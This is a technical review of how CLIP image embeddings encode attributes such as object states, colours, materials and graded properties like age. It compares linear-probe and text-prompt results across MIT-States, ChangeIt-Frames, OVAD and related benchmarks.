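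Surface finish has the lowest average and the least evidence. The smallest photograph counts consistent with the scores are 13 for "shiny", 21 for "dull", 16 for "smooth" and 15 for "rough". Recognising three shiny things out of 13 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 8% to 50%. BVM's 27% for "rough", its only score above zero in this family, would mean it recognised four photographs out of 15.

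### Sixteen zeros

BVM scores zero on 16 adjectives: blunt, closed, cloudy, dull, fallen, full, grimy, runny, shattered, shiny, smooth, splintered, squished, standing, upright and viscous. Logistic regression also scores zero on three of these (fallen, runny and viscous), so readers cannot infer from the table how many test photographs those three had.

Most of the other 13 adjectives are rare. The smallest count that fits the accuracy is 30 or less for all of them except "shattered", which has at least 55. Any one of these counts could be too low, since 13 correct answers out of 52 give the same accuracy as one out of four. But a true count near 100 would give a smallest count of 30 or less only if it happened to share a large factor with the number of correct answers, and that would not happen for a dozen adjectives.

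BVM is weak mostly on rare adjectives, and this pattern holds beyond the zeros. From "curved" onwards, 24 adjectives have at least 100 test images, and on these logistic regression averages 46% and BVM 42%. On the 23 adjectives whose smallest fitting count is 30 or less, logistic regression averages 41% and BVM 17%.

The training targets explain this better than BVM's lack of a bias term does. Suppose that BVM minimises squared errors, and that 60 of about 43,000 training images carry the adjective. A basis vector that gives every image a score of 0 has a total error of 60. Raising all scores by 0.05 would reduce the error on those 60 images by about 6 but add about 107 on the others. Unless some direction singles out the 60 images, the error is lowest when all scores are close to zero, and a more common adjective then wins. A bias fitted to these data would normally be lower for a rare adjective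 than for a common one, so adding one would make the rare adjective win even less often.

Logistic regression is subject to the same imbalance, but its weight vectors can have any length. A small difference along one direction between shattered things and other broken things can therefore produce a large difference in score. A BVM vector always has length 1, which limits how much the scores of two similar images can differ.

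Rarity does not explain every failure. "Narrow" has at least 86 test images, of which BVM recognises one and logistic regression recognises 21. "Thin" has a similar meaning and is about twice as common, so BVM may be labelling narrow things "thin". It may be labelling shattered things "broken" for the same reason. Checking this would require a table of which adjectives each method confuses, which the paper does not include.

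The zeros are weak evidence about CLIP, because logistic regression finds 21 of 55 shattered things and 10 of 21 splintered ones using embeddings from the same model. The embeddings therefore contain information that BVM's linear readout misses. A simple check would be to add a constant to the scores of rare adjectives after training, then count how many of their photographs BVM recovers and how many photographs of common adjectives it loses.

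### Adjectives that mean nearly the same

The list of 115 adjectives contains many near-synonyms, and a method that confuses them is marked wrong even when its answer fits the picture. The photograph labelled "melted" that both methods called "molten" was a training image, but both also answered "melted" for one test image labelled "molten". *Learning Conditional Attributes for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2023) gives a similar case from another recognition system, which answered "sunny creek" for a photograph labelled "winding stream". The photograph shows sunlight on the water, so the answer describes it just as well, but both words count as wrong.

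This would explain the low scores in the creases family, whose four adjectives are hard to tell apart even in words. It also fits the high scores for "mossy" and "rusty", which have no close rivals on the list. But it cannot explain the overall order of the families, because age comes second in the table despite containing two pairs of near-synonyms, "ancient" with "old" and "new" with "modern".

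Confusion between near-synonyms does not fully explain the results for wetness. If a method could not tell damp from wet and always chose "wet", the more common word, its recall would be very low for "damp" but high for "wet". Yet logistic regression misses 72 of the 104 wet things, and BVM misses 87. The methods may have labelled some of these "damp" or "muddy", which would be easy to check by counting either answer as correct. Merging the near-synonyms and retraining would be fairer still, because the classifiers would no longer have to separate photographs that differ only in the search phrase.

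### Labels that people do not choose

The labels come from Bing queries. Isola and colleagues had people judge the adjective for only 218 combinations of an adjective, its opposite and a noun, to test how well their system ordered photographs from one state to the other. They say the main sources of bad search results are phrases that are also product names, rare combinations, and concepts that are hard to picture. Newman and colleagues criticise the collection for missing and inaccurate state labels.

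*A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* reports the only direct measurement among these works of how often people agree with the MIT-States labels. Crowd workers saw one photograph from each of 500 adjective–noun pairs, along with the adjectives that MIT-States uses for that noun. They picked the best and second-best adjectives, or answered "none of the above" or "I don't know". Averaged over adjectives, their first choice matched the label 31.79% of the time, and one of their two choices matched it 47% of the time. Replacing the second choice with a random adjective would have given 42%. As an attention check, the workers also saw 30 photographs that each had two obvious adjectives. Their first choice was right for 88% of these, and their top two always included a right answer.

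The researchers conclude that about 70% of the labels are noise, and *WARM-CAT* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure as the share of labels that are incorrect. That reading is too strong, because a worker who picks "small" for a broken bottle has not shown that "broken" is wrong. Other labels are wrong. For example, *Learning Graph Embeddings for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* shows a photograph labelled as thawed meat that contains none. The experiment does not distinguish wrong labels like this one from correct labels that the worker did not pick.

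The classifiers' scores are also evidence against 70% of the labels being random. If all adjective–noun pairs had equally many photographs, someone who knew only the noun and guessed among its adjectives would be right 12.5% of the time (245 nouns divided by 1,962 pairs). If 32% of the labels were true and the rest were random picks from the noun's adjectives, a perfect judge of pictures could expect to score about 32% plus an eighth of the remaining 68%, or roughly 40%. Logistic regression scores 45%, and BVM scored 66% when the noun was fixed, which is too high even allowing for the smaller number of states in that test. Much of the apparent noise must therefore be regular enough for a classifier to learn.

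Logistic regression averages 42.4% per adjective, compared with 31.8% for the crowd workers, although the workers chose from a short list for each noun and the classifier chose from all 115 adjectives. But the classifier was trained on some 43,000 labelled examples. From these it could learn what Bing tends to return for "ancient", such as certain buildings, camera angles or lighting, whether or not a person would call the result ancient. A score on these labels therefore measures agreement with Bing's search results for an adjective, which only partly reflect its ordinary meaning.

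Noise could produce differences between families only if it affected some adjectives more than others. It plausibly does, because "damp" and "dull" are harder to picture than "mossy", and a search engine would find fewer good examples of them. The published averages do not break down the crowd workers' answers by adjective, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Two groups have tried to correct the labels. *Learning to Compose Soft Prompts for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) describes adding a second adjective to the labels of some test images. To keep the list short, annotators chose from five candidates per image, which were selected using CLIP. An attribute that CLIP recognizes poorly would seldom be among those five, so the new labels are a doubtful basis for measuring which attributes CLIP misses.

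Yan and colleagues went further and used InternVL-3-8b, a model that takes both images and text, to relabel the whole collection. They then removed rare labels and images with low similarity to their new label, which left only 14,079 images and 141 attributes. Recognition systems score better on this version despite having less training data, which the researchers take as proof that the labels are cleaner. But the filter could produce the same improvement by removing photographs that are difficult for such models. No one has repeated Oprea and Powers's test on either repaired version.

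### What the object gives away

Oprea and Powers shuffled the photographs within each adjective, so nearly every noun appears in both the training and the test set. A classifier for "young" can therefore learn which objects tend to be called young. Isola and colleagues illustrate old and young with a bear, an elephant, a tiger, a horse and an iguana, and old and new with cars, bikes, laptops, computers and shoes. Recognising an animal is enough to rule out most of the 115 adjectives, and CLIP is very good at recognising animals.

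Knowing only the noun raises a guesser's accuracy from 0.9% to roughly 12.5%, as calculated above. Logistic regression reaches 45%, so the object alone does not explain the result. But a classifier can combine the object with other hints. If most of the wet animals in the collection were dogs and most of the dry ones were lizards, it could often tell wet from dry by recognizing the species, without detecting any water.

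An adjective that applies to few nouns should benefit most. Each adjective–noun pair contributes about 5.5 test images, so the test counts put "young" at roughly eight or nine nouns, "wet" at about 19 and "old" at about 41. "Old" covers far more nouns than "young", yet its recall under logistic regression is slightly higher, at 55%, so a narrow range of objects does not fully explain the high scores in the age family.

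Logistic regression finds 67% of the mossy things but only 26% of the thick ones. Rarity and breadth don't explain the gap, since "mossy" and "thick" have 187 and 197 test images and cover about 34 and 36 nouns. Moss looks much the same on a branch and on a roof, while thickness is a matter of proportion, so a thick book looks little like a thick rope. "Thick" may also have noisier labels, but the appearance of the attribute seems to matter as well as the objects that have it.

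Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, measured the shortcut on a different collection, McRae×THINGS, which lists attributes for 1,854 kinds of object. Taste isn't visible, but a linear probe on image embeddings can learn "tastes good" by detecting food, since everything with that attribute is food. For each attribute, they calculated the largest share of its objects that falls into a single broad category, such as food or mammals, and compared this with the probe's score. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings tended to score higher when this share was larger, with a correlation of 0.594, the highest among the models they compared.

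### Splitting by noun

Isola and colleagues held out whole nouns, which removes the most direct form of the shortcut. They also preferred negative examples from nouns that occur with the adjective. The examples for "sliced" would then include both sliced and unsliced tomatoes, so recognising a tomato would not help the classifier.

Their accuracy over all 115 adjectives was 11.72%. It rose to 12.46% when the system first used the whole set of photographs to identify which adjectives were relevant to the new noun, then chose only among those. Both figures include a step that encourages similar photographs to receive the same label, and accuracy was lower without it. The gap between these figures and the 45% from CLIP is weak evidence about the effect of the split, because the image features also changed. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from the better encoder and how much from training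 on the same nouns. Oprea and Powers did not run their own test with whole nouns held out, which would have shown this.

Isola and colleagues also varied how unfamiliar the new noun was by removing the nouns closest to it in meaning from the training set. Accuracy fell by an amount that depended on the attribute, but stayed well above chance. The ordering of computers from old to new got worse quickly once laptops were removed, while the ordering of rooms from cluttered to empty held up better. They suggest that clutter looks similar everywhere, since busy scenes become flat and uniform when they empty. If CLIP behaves the same way, a split by noun would lower the high scores for age in the pooled test more than the score for "cluttered", which is 61% under logistic regression.

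*Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published results with CLIP. They trained a logistic regression for each of 211 attributes in McRae×THINGS and tested it on kinds of object that were absent from training. The splits differ in how similar the test objects can be to the training objects. The random split can put a cup in training and a mug in the test, while the strictest split puts a whole category, such as containers, in either training or the test. Results are measured by F1 selectivity, which is the F1 score minus the F1 expected from random guessing. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right).

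| Encoder | Random split by object | Clusters of similar objects held out | Whole categories held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| SigLIP | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.1 |
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 |

CLIP loses about a quarter of its score between the random split and the strictest one. SigLIP, which also learned from images and captions, loses 29%, and Swin-V2, which learned from images without text, loses more than 40%. Most of what the CLIP probes learn about an attribute therefore carries over to unrelated objects, at least for the attributes in this collection. The loss is an imperfect measure of the shortcut, because Fircă and colleagues found it hard to keep the share of positive examples equal in the training and test sets when they held out whole categories. Some attributes occur almost entirely within one category, so holding out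 that category leaves few examples to learn from.

These attributes also differ from the states in MIT-States. "Has four legs" is true of dogs in general, so the test measures whether a probe can recognise something typical of a kind of object it has not seen. Telling a wet dog from a dry one requires embeddings to differ between objects of the same kind, which a collection that labels kinds of object cannot test. A test of this would have to apply Uselis and colleagues' standard that one set of probes should recognise an attribute whatever else the image shows.

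Results for CLIP on states of unfamiliar objects are harder to find. *Recognizing Unseen States of Unknown Objects by Leveraging Knowledge Graphs* (2023) compares systems on the object-state part of MIT-States without telling them what the object is. Eleven systems designed to recognise adjective and noun together did worse when every object label was replaced with the word "object", which again suggests that having the noun helps to name the state. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP scored between 39.6 and 45.6 on a 100-point scale that combines accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar states. But the test holds out only states, and the same objects appear in training and testing, so a model can still use what it has learned about each object.

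## Matching images to text prompts for states, colours and materials

The classifiers in the two MIT-States tests learned from labelled photographs, whereas text matching relies on prompts. A poor text-matching score is harder to interpret because the fault may lie in the image embedding, the prompt's embedding, or how well the two are aligned.

### Ten prompts per frame

Newman and colleagues tested text matching on object states. Their collection, ChangeIt-Frames, contains 25,735 frames showing 44 kinds of object in 96 states. The frames come from 650 instructional videos in which someone changes an object, for instance by slicing an apple.

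For each frame, CLIP ViT-L/14 chose among ten prompts such as "whole apple" or "fried bacon". One prompt was correct, one or more named other states of the same object, and the rest were chosen at random. An answer counted towards the object score if it named the right object in any state, and towards the state score only if it was the correct prompt. CLIP scored 91.8% for objects and 61.4% for states.

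A model can score well above the 10% chance level for states just by recognising the object. The 96 states are spread over 44 objects, so most objects can have only two, typically one from before the change and one from after it. A model that recognised the object and then guessed its state would be right a little under half the time. CLIP picked the right state in 67% of the frames where it found the object (61.4 divided by 91.8), so it reads something about the state, but much less than a comparison with 10% suggests.

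The number of frames also overstates the amount of evidence, because frames from the same video look alike. There are about 40 frames per video and 15 videos per object. Some labels are also wrong. On a subset of 1,736 frames with labels checked by people, CLIP's state score rose to 65.5%.

### The same frames with harder prompts

Newman and colleagues then replaced some of the wrong prompts with distractors, which describe the right object in a wrong state. For melted chocolate, these included "solid chocolate" and "chocolate that is not melted". CLIP often chose a distractor, and its state score fell from 61.4% to 40.8%. Its object score hardly changed, at 92.5%.

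Both versions of the test used the same CLIP image embeddings, so the fall of 21 points is not evidence that the embeddings lack anything. Some of the fall comes from having more prompts about the right object, which leaves more ways to be wrong. The text encoder may account for some of the rest. If it gives little weight to "not", it places "chocolate that is not melted" close to "melted chocolate", and incidental differences between the two vectors decide the answer.

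Newman and colleagues compared several models on the checked subset. They also cropped each frame to a box that people had drawn around the object. The table gives the state scores.

| Model | Standard prompts, whole frame | Standard prompts, cropped | Distractors, whole frame | Distractors, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.5% | 64.2% | 46.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 65.3% | 64.2% | 46.6% | 45.5% |
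| ALIGN | 71.5% | 70.2% | 50.2% | 54.8% |
| SigLIP | 79.1% | 78.9% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| FLAVA | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 68.6% |

SigLIP, a later model with the same two-encoder design, scores 14 points higher than CLIP with standard prompts and 11 points higher with distractors. Distractors lower its score by 22 points, slightly more than they lower CLIP's. FLAVA scores lowest with standard prompts and highest with distractors, which barely affect it. On the full collection, its state score does drop with distractors, from 63.3% to 56.0%, but only because it picks the wrong object more often. When it picks the right object, it picks the right state about two-thirds of the time with either set of prompts.

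Newman and colleagues suggest that FLAVA does well because it represents individual image patches and can connect words to regions. But FLAVA also gains the most from cropping, which should add little if it already connected words to the right region. Another explanation is that FLAVA was trained on plain text as well as image–caption pairs, which may have made its text encoder better at distinguishing "melted" from "not melted". This seems the more natural explanation, since the distractors change only the text.

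### Cropping to the object

The cropping experiment tested the idea that CLIP treats a picture as a bag of concepts and loses track of which concept belongs to which object. To check that cropping can fix this, Newman and colleagues first used computer-generated scenes in the style of CLEVR, a dataset of images of simple coloured solids. Each scene had two objects, such as a red sphere and a blue cube. For each object, CLIP chose among five descriptions, two of which swapped the colours and shapes ("red cube", "blue sphere"). On the validation scenes, CLIP chose correctly 7.2% of the time when shown the whole image and 94.1% of the time when shown one object in isolation.

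An isolated view of the red sphere contains nothing blue and no cube, so CLIP is less likely to choose the swapped descriptions. CLIP could evidently recognise the colours and shapes all along. For states, cropping changed CLIP's score by about one point in either direction, which is within the margin of error for 1,736 frames. Confusion between objects is therefore not the main reason for CLIP's errors on states.

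The result is also some evidence against the idea that CLIP recognises a sliced apple by the knife and cutting board. If CLIP relied heavily on the surroundings, cropping should have lowered its score. But a rectangular crop of a sliced apple still contains some of the board, so the test doesn't rule out that reliance.

### Is the state missing from the embedding?

Newman and colleagues conclude that CLIP's text and image embeddings lack information that would distinguish states. They base this on t-SNE plots, which map embeddings onto a plane so that close neighbours stay close. In the plot of prompts, "whole apple" and "sliced apple" lie together, away from the prompts about other objects. In the plot of bacon images, the two states overlap, and cropping an image moves it further than changing the bacon's state does.

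These plots show that the state has a small effect on distances between embeddings, but it may still be possible to read the state from an embedding. Suppose that frying shifts the embedding of bacon by 0.1 along one direction, and that frames of the same state have a standard deviation of 0.03 along it. Along each of a hundred other directions, which reflect the pan, the lighting and the framing, the standard deviation is 0.05. The average squared distance between two frames is then 0.502 if they show the same state and 0.512 if they don't. Individual pairs vary by far more than this 2% difference, so a frame's nearest neighbours are almost useless for predicting its state. Yet a linear probe that used only the first direction would label 95% of the frames correctly.

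The text-matching scores count against the stronger conclusion. A text prompt is a linear readout of the image embedding, and its accuracy in identifying the state was better than chance, so the embedding must contain some information about the state. A trained weight vector w would do at least as well as the prompt on the frames it was fitted to.

Text prompts miss much of what CLIP's image embeddings hold about objects. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, asked 25 versions of CLIP to recognise everyday objects in videos that blind and low-vision people had recorded. Average accuracy was 58.9% with the object's name as the prompt, and 88.3% when they replaced each prompt with the average embedding of five example images. The examples had an advantage over names because they could show the same mug or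 key ring that appeared in the test, but the image embeddings still clearly held information that the names didn't extract.

Nobody appears to have published the obvious test, a linear probe on ChangeIt-Frames. The test frames would have to come from videos not used in training, or the probe could succeed by recognising the setting, such as a kitchen, instead of the object's state. *MSCI* (2025) similarly trains separate networks for states and objects on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings, but those networks are non-linear, and the method also tunes the vectors for the state and object words. Its results therefore cannot show what a linear probe would find in the unchanged image embedding.

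### Parts of birds

ChangeIt-Frames gives one score for all its states. Other studies break text matching down by attribute family, though they set CLIP quite different tasks.

*Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on photographs of 200 bird species. GPT-4, working from text alone, listed attributes of each species, such as red wings, and the researchers paired every true description with five false ones ("A bird with green wings"). CLIP chose the true description 33% of the time, compared with 16.6% by chance. On the same photographs, it picked the correct species from all 200 about 63% of the time.

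| Family | CLIP | GPT-4-vision |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 38% | 72% |
| Size | 38% | 74% |
| Shape | 23% | 81% |

The averages for size and shape are a little higher than the plain means of the body parts, which are 34% and 20%. CLIP's scores differ widely between parts, with 50% on body colour and 2% on head shape. A score of 2% is far below chance, so a false description must have scored higher than the true one almost every time, whatever the photograph showed. "Beak" and "bill" mean the same thing, yet CLIP scores 15% on beak shape and 31% on bill shape. The two rows may cover different species, but a gap this large suggests that the wording matters.

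GPT-4-vision's scores show that most of the descriptions fit the photographs, though the model may not have used the part of the image being described. It scored 86% on body size, which a photograph seldom shows, probably because it recognised the kind of bird. CLIP could have inferred attributes in the same way but mostly failed to do so.

Newer models also do poorly on shape. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images in words, on the attributes of the same bird collection. The model averaged 29% for shape, 40% for colour, 45% for pattern, 53% for size and 63% for bill length. Only the low shape score is informative here, because the number of possible answers varies. Bill length has three possible answers, and most colour questions have about fifteen.

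### Colour and material as descriptions of objects

Massiceti and colleagues labelled 208 objects with both a colour and a material. They then used CLIP to pick the right object from a list, with descriptions that named either the colour ("yellow mug") or the material ("plastic cup"). CLIP's accuracy was 7.1 percentage points higher with colours.

This test measures how much an adjective helps CLIP pick out an object, not whether CLIP can identify the object's material. Part of the gap may come from the objects themselves. If most household items are plastic, the word "plastic" rules out few candidates. The similarity scores avoid this problem because they compare each image only with descriptions of its own object. Adding the colour to the object's bare name raised the average score from 24.07 to 25.20, while adding the correct material lowered it slightly, to 23.88.

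Massiceti and colleagues connect this with the captions that CLIP-like models learn from. Captions in three large public collections mention colours about four times as often as materials, after adjusting for the number of words counted. This is consistent with the explanation that CLIP learns what captions usually mention, although word counts cannot establish the cause.

### Grey, black and white

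CLIP has a gap even in matching images to colours. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, generated 440,000 images, each showing one plain shape on a plain background, using eleven basic colours. They gave CLIP the prompt "The color of the object is {}" with each colour name in turn.

| Object | Background | CLIP names the object's colour | CLIP names the background's colour |
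|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | Coloured | 83.4% | 16.5% |
| Coloured | Black, grey or white | 92.9% | 4.6% |
| Black, grey or white | Black, grey or white | 73.7% | 24.9% |
| Black, grey or white | Coloured | 0.15% | 99.8% |

CLIP almost always labels a grey triangle on a pink background "pink" when the prompts are about the shape's colour. When the prompts are about the background, it tends to choose the shape's colour instead, and it labels a grey background behind a coloured shape correctly 5.5% of the time.

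The third row shows that the image embedding can distinguish black, grey and white from one another. CLIP fails only when a stronger colour is also present, and the name of that colour then scores higher. The cause is probably not rarity in captions, since "black" is a common caption word. Arias and colleagues could have learned more by removing the names of the bright colours from the list. If "grey" then scored highest for the triangle on pink, that would show that the embedding contains the grey and that CLIP missed it only because the name of a brighter colour scored higher.

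### A ranking from heat maps

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ranked five attribute families in *Grad-ECLIP* without using labels chosen by CLIP. Their method produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect the similarity between an image and a text. For 50 CLEVR scenes, they compared the map for a phrase such as "red object" with the true outline of the red objects. The average cosine similarity between map and outline was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for location.

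A high value means that the right region influenced the score, but the answer can still be wrong. The map for "red object" could fall on the red cube even if "blue object" had a higher similarity to the image. The value also depends on the size of the target. In CLEVR, half the objects are typically rubber, few share any one colour, and "small" objects cover small areas, so even a random map would overlap with these targets to different degrees.

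Zhao and colleagues report four other measures, and the order changes between them. Shape is slightly ahead of colour on one, material is ahead of shape on another, and location is slightly ahead of size on a third. Size and location rank fairly consistently low, but the order of shape and material varies. Zhao and colleagues warn that they used few images and that no heat map is completely faithful to the model.

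Another of their experiments helps explain why states are hard to identify by text matching. They scored images against a noun alone and against the same noun with a wrong adjective, such as "white horse" for a picture of a horse that isn't white. The phrase with the adjective usually scored only a little lower, and its heat map still fell on the horse. If most of the similarity comes from the noun, prompts for two states of the same object will get nearly the same score.

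### Benchmarks with many attributes

Two larger benchmarks use ordinary photographs and many kinds of attributes. OVAD, introduced in *Open-Vocabulary Attribute Detection*, covers 117 attributes of about 14,300 objects, with 1.4 million annotations, or nearly 100 per object. One bear, for example, is labelled white, adult, big, soft and wet. VAW, by Pham and colleagues, covers 260,895 objects but has only about 3.6 labels per object, counting both attributes the object has and attributes it lacks.

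The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP). For each attribute, it sorts the objects by score and checks how near the top the true cases come, then averages over the attributes. When OVAD's creators supplied the outline box of each object, the results were:

| Method | mAP |
|---|---|
| Chance | 8.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 16.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 17.0 |
| BLIP | 24.3 |
| X-VLM | 28.1 |
| Supervised model | 48.2 |

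CLIP closes about a fifth of the gap between chance and the supervised model, and X-VLM closes about half. The supervised model is not a probe on CLIP embeddings, so CLIP's remaining gap reflects both information missing from its embeddings and information that is there but that the prompts don't extract.

CLIP-based detectors, which must also find the object, do worse still. *LOWA* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 11.1 for OWL-ViT, a detector built from CLIP's two encoders. The paper's own detector also starts from CLIP's weights but trains on attribute labels, and it scored 18.7. Further training on the same data lowered OWL-ViT's score to 10.2, so the training method evidently mattered as well as the data.

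These averages combine different types of attribute, so the FG-OVD benchmark is more useful for comparing results by type. *The devil is in the fine-grained details* (2023) describes the benchmark, which pairs a correct description of an object with incorrect ones that change a single attribute of one type, such as material. The detector has to locate the object and prefer the correct description. *HA-FGOVD* (2024) gives the results for two sizes of OWL-ViT, and *SL-Ground* (2026) gives those for Grounding DINO, a detector that does not use CLIP.

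| Detector | Colour | Material | Pattern | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT B/16 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 26.6 | 34.1 |
| OWL-ViT L/14 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 36.0 | 29.2 |
| Grounding DINO | 41.4 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 26.2 |

The smaller OWL-ViT scores eight points higher on colour than on material, but the larger one scores one point lower, so models built on CLIP do not always do better on colour. The scores for transparency are the least certain because the validation set has only 119 examples of it, compared with 1,326 for colour. Fine-tuning raised the SL-Ground detector's average score from 18.0 to 61.6.

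The most recent work on VAW mostly tests models that answer in words. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B yes-or-no questions about colours, materials and states, and examined which words led it to answer "yes" wrongly. The model's prior leaning towards a word helped to predict these errors for colours but not for materials (a correlation of 0.03), where the strength of the visual signal was a better predictor (0.75). Low scores for material and colour can therefore have different causes.

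Scores for each attribute family also depend on which words researchers assign to it. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) removed "murky" from VAW's colours, because it mostly describes water, and "snowy" and "furry" from its materials. It also merged "light yellow" into "yellow". *Compositional Caching for Training-free Open-vocabulary Attribute Detection* (2025) states that attribute labels are often incomplete and subjective, or lack a frame of reference.

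### What the wording changes

A prompt's wording can greatly affect the result. In Arias and colleagues' images of a coloured shape on a coloured background, CLIP matched the shape's colour 20% of the time when the prompts were bare colour names. Adding "The color of the object is" raised this to 83%.

Rewording the prompt did not help when the image contained text. Arias and colleagues also showed CLIP colour names printed in a different colour, such as the word "green" in red letters on a blue background. With each of five wordings, including "The word is written in {} font", CLIP got the colour of the letters right at most 2.4% of the time and gave the printed word in 60% to 85% of cases.

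Including the object's name in the prompt has the largest effect. Attributes add little when the name is present and are a weak substitute for it. Baron and colleagues had a language model describe each bird species in several sentences, then replaced the species name with a general word such as "bird". CLIP ViT-L/14 identified 62.6% of the birds from the name alone, 64.0% from the name with the description, and 19.8% from the description without the name. When the descriptions were short phrases that each covered one body part, accuracy without the name was 3.6%.

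There is no settled rule on whether attribute prompts should name the object. *OvarNet* (2023) uses a weighted average of two forms, "A photo of something that is [attribute]" and one that includes the category. Guo and colleagues found that some of CLIP's own templates already contain adjectives, which can contradict the attribute. For example, "A photo of a large {}" works for object names but not for "small". They removed such templates before training.

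Attribute scores are so close together that a slight shift in a prompt's vector can change their ranking. *ArtVLM* (2024) shows a photograph from VAW whose labels include "tall", "clean" and "thin". The ten attributes with the highest similarity ranged from "vertical" at 0.297 to "old fashioned" at 0.295, and none of those three labels was among them.

### How the modality gap favours some labels

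The gap between image and text embeddings is one source of such shifts. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, a study from September 2026, examines a simple way to close it. Let g be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. The correction moves every image embedding x to x − αg and every prompt embedding t to t + αg, where α sets the strength. The new score is

(x − αg)·(t + αg) = x·t + α x·g − α g·t − α²|g|²

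For a given image, the second and fourth terms are the same for every prompt and cannot affect the choice. The third term, −α g·t, differs between prompts but does not depend on the image. It acts like the constant b in the general readout formula, except that nobody fitted it to any labels. Some labels simply receive a bonus. (The study rescales the vectors to length 1 afterwards, so the formula is approximate.)

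On ten image collections with CLIP ViT-B/32, a mild correction raised accuracy, but a correction at α = 0.5 lowered it by an average of 15.1 points compared with no correction. The labels with the largest bonus tended to gain the most predictions, and the five most favoured wrong labels received 67% of the answers that changed from right to wrong. Subtracting the bonus from the scores recovered part of the loss in most collections, which is good evidence that the bonus causes the loss. The larger ViT-L/14 had the same problem and lost 10.5 points.

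Ordinary text matching contains a similar bonus even before any correction. If m is the average image embedding, then x·t = m·t + (x − m)·t, and the first term gives each prompt the same bonus on every photograph. The study removed this bonus by subtracting the average from each set of embeddings. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on flowers and rose by 4.1 on satellite images. With the template "a photo of a {class name}" instead of "a satellite photo of a {class name}", the gain on satellite images was 15.3 points. Much of the harm from a badly chosen template can therefore come from the bonus. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem. On one collection, descriptions written by a language model raised accuracy from 62.3% to 63.5%, but overcorrection still did similar damage.

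Most of the ten collections label objects, but one consists of 47 kinds of texture. On that collection, varying α from −0.5 to 0.5 changed accuracy by up to 16 points, and the bonus predicted which textures CLIP chose more often, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Prompts for states may be more vulnerable, since "whole apple" and "sliced apple" have such similar embeddings that a small bonus could decide between them. A bonus cannot fully explain the results for grey, however, because it would be the same for every image, and CLIP does choose "grey" when no bright colour is present.

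Measuring the effect on states would require no new labels or training. Subtracting each prompt's average similarity over all the frames in ChangeIt-Frames would remove the advantage some prompts have regardless of the image. If CLIP's state score then rose well above 61.4%, the prompts would explain part of its apparent inability to recognise states.

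## Ordering faces by age and photographs by other graded properties

The experiments so far gave each image a label, such as wet or grey. But many attributes, such as the age of a face or the size of a crowd, come in degrees. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tested whether one direction in the embedding is enough to sort photographs by such an attribute. With CLIP, this worked well for age, crowd size and the up-and-down angle of a head. It mostly failed for how far a head was turned to one side or tilted towards a shoulder.

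### Fitting a rank axis

Sonthalia and colleagues call such a direction a rank axis. It is a vector v of length 1 that satisfies the following condition for any two images x₁ and x₂ in a collection:

if A(x₁) ≥ A(x₂), then v·z₁ ≥ v·z₂

Here A(x) is the true value of the attribute, such as the person's age, and z is the embedding. The condition strictly requires identical scores for two people of the same age, so no real collection meets it exactly. A good fit to the training images would also be weak evidence when the collection is small, because a linear readout can then fit even shuffled labels.

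Sonthalia and colleagues fitted a rank axis on one set of images and tested it on another. They used linear regression, which chooses w and b so that w·z + b comes close to the label, where z is the image embedding. The constant b and the length of w don't affect the order, so the rank axis is w scaled to length 1. The score is the Spearman correlation ρ between the true order of the test images and their order along the axis. Because regression fits the label values rather than their order, a low ρ does not strictly rule out an axis that orders the images better.

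A high ρ does not guarantee accurate values either. On UCF-QNRF, a collection of crowd photographs, the axis for one CLIP encoder reached a ρ of 0.86, but the regression misjudged the number of people by 246 on average, compared with 80 for a specialised system. For faces aged 21 to 60, the same encoder's regression was off by 4.25 years, close to the 3.83 years of a specialised system.

### Results for CLIP

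The study covers seven encoders and nine datasets. Three of the encoders are versions of CLIP: a ResNet50 with 1,024 numbers per embedding, a ViT-B/32 with 512, and a ConvNeXt-L from the OpenCLIP project with 768. The other four learned from images without captions. One of these, DINOv2, learns by matching its own outputs for different crops of a picture.

| Attribute (dataset) | Range of labels | CLIP ResNet50 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ConvNeXt-L | DINOv2 |
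|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 21–60 years | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Age (Adience) | 8 age groups | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Crowd count (UCF-QNRF) | 49–12,865 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Crowd count (ShanghaiTech-A) | 33–3,139 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Crowd count (ShanghaiTech-B) | 9–578 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Aesthetics (AVA) | ratings 1–10 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
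| Aesthetics (KonIQ-10k) | ratings 1–100 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Recency (Historical Color Images) | 5 decades | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Head pitch (BIWI) | ±60° | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
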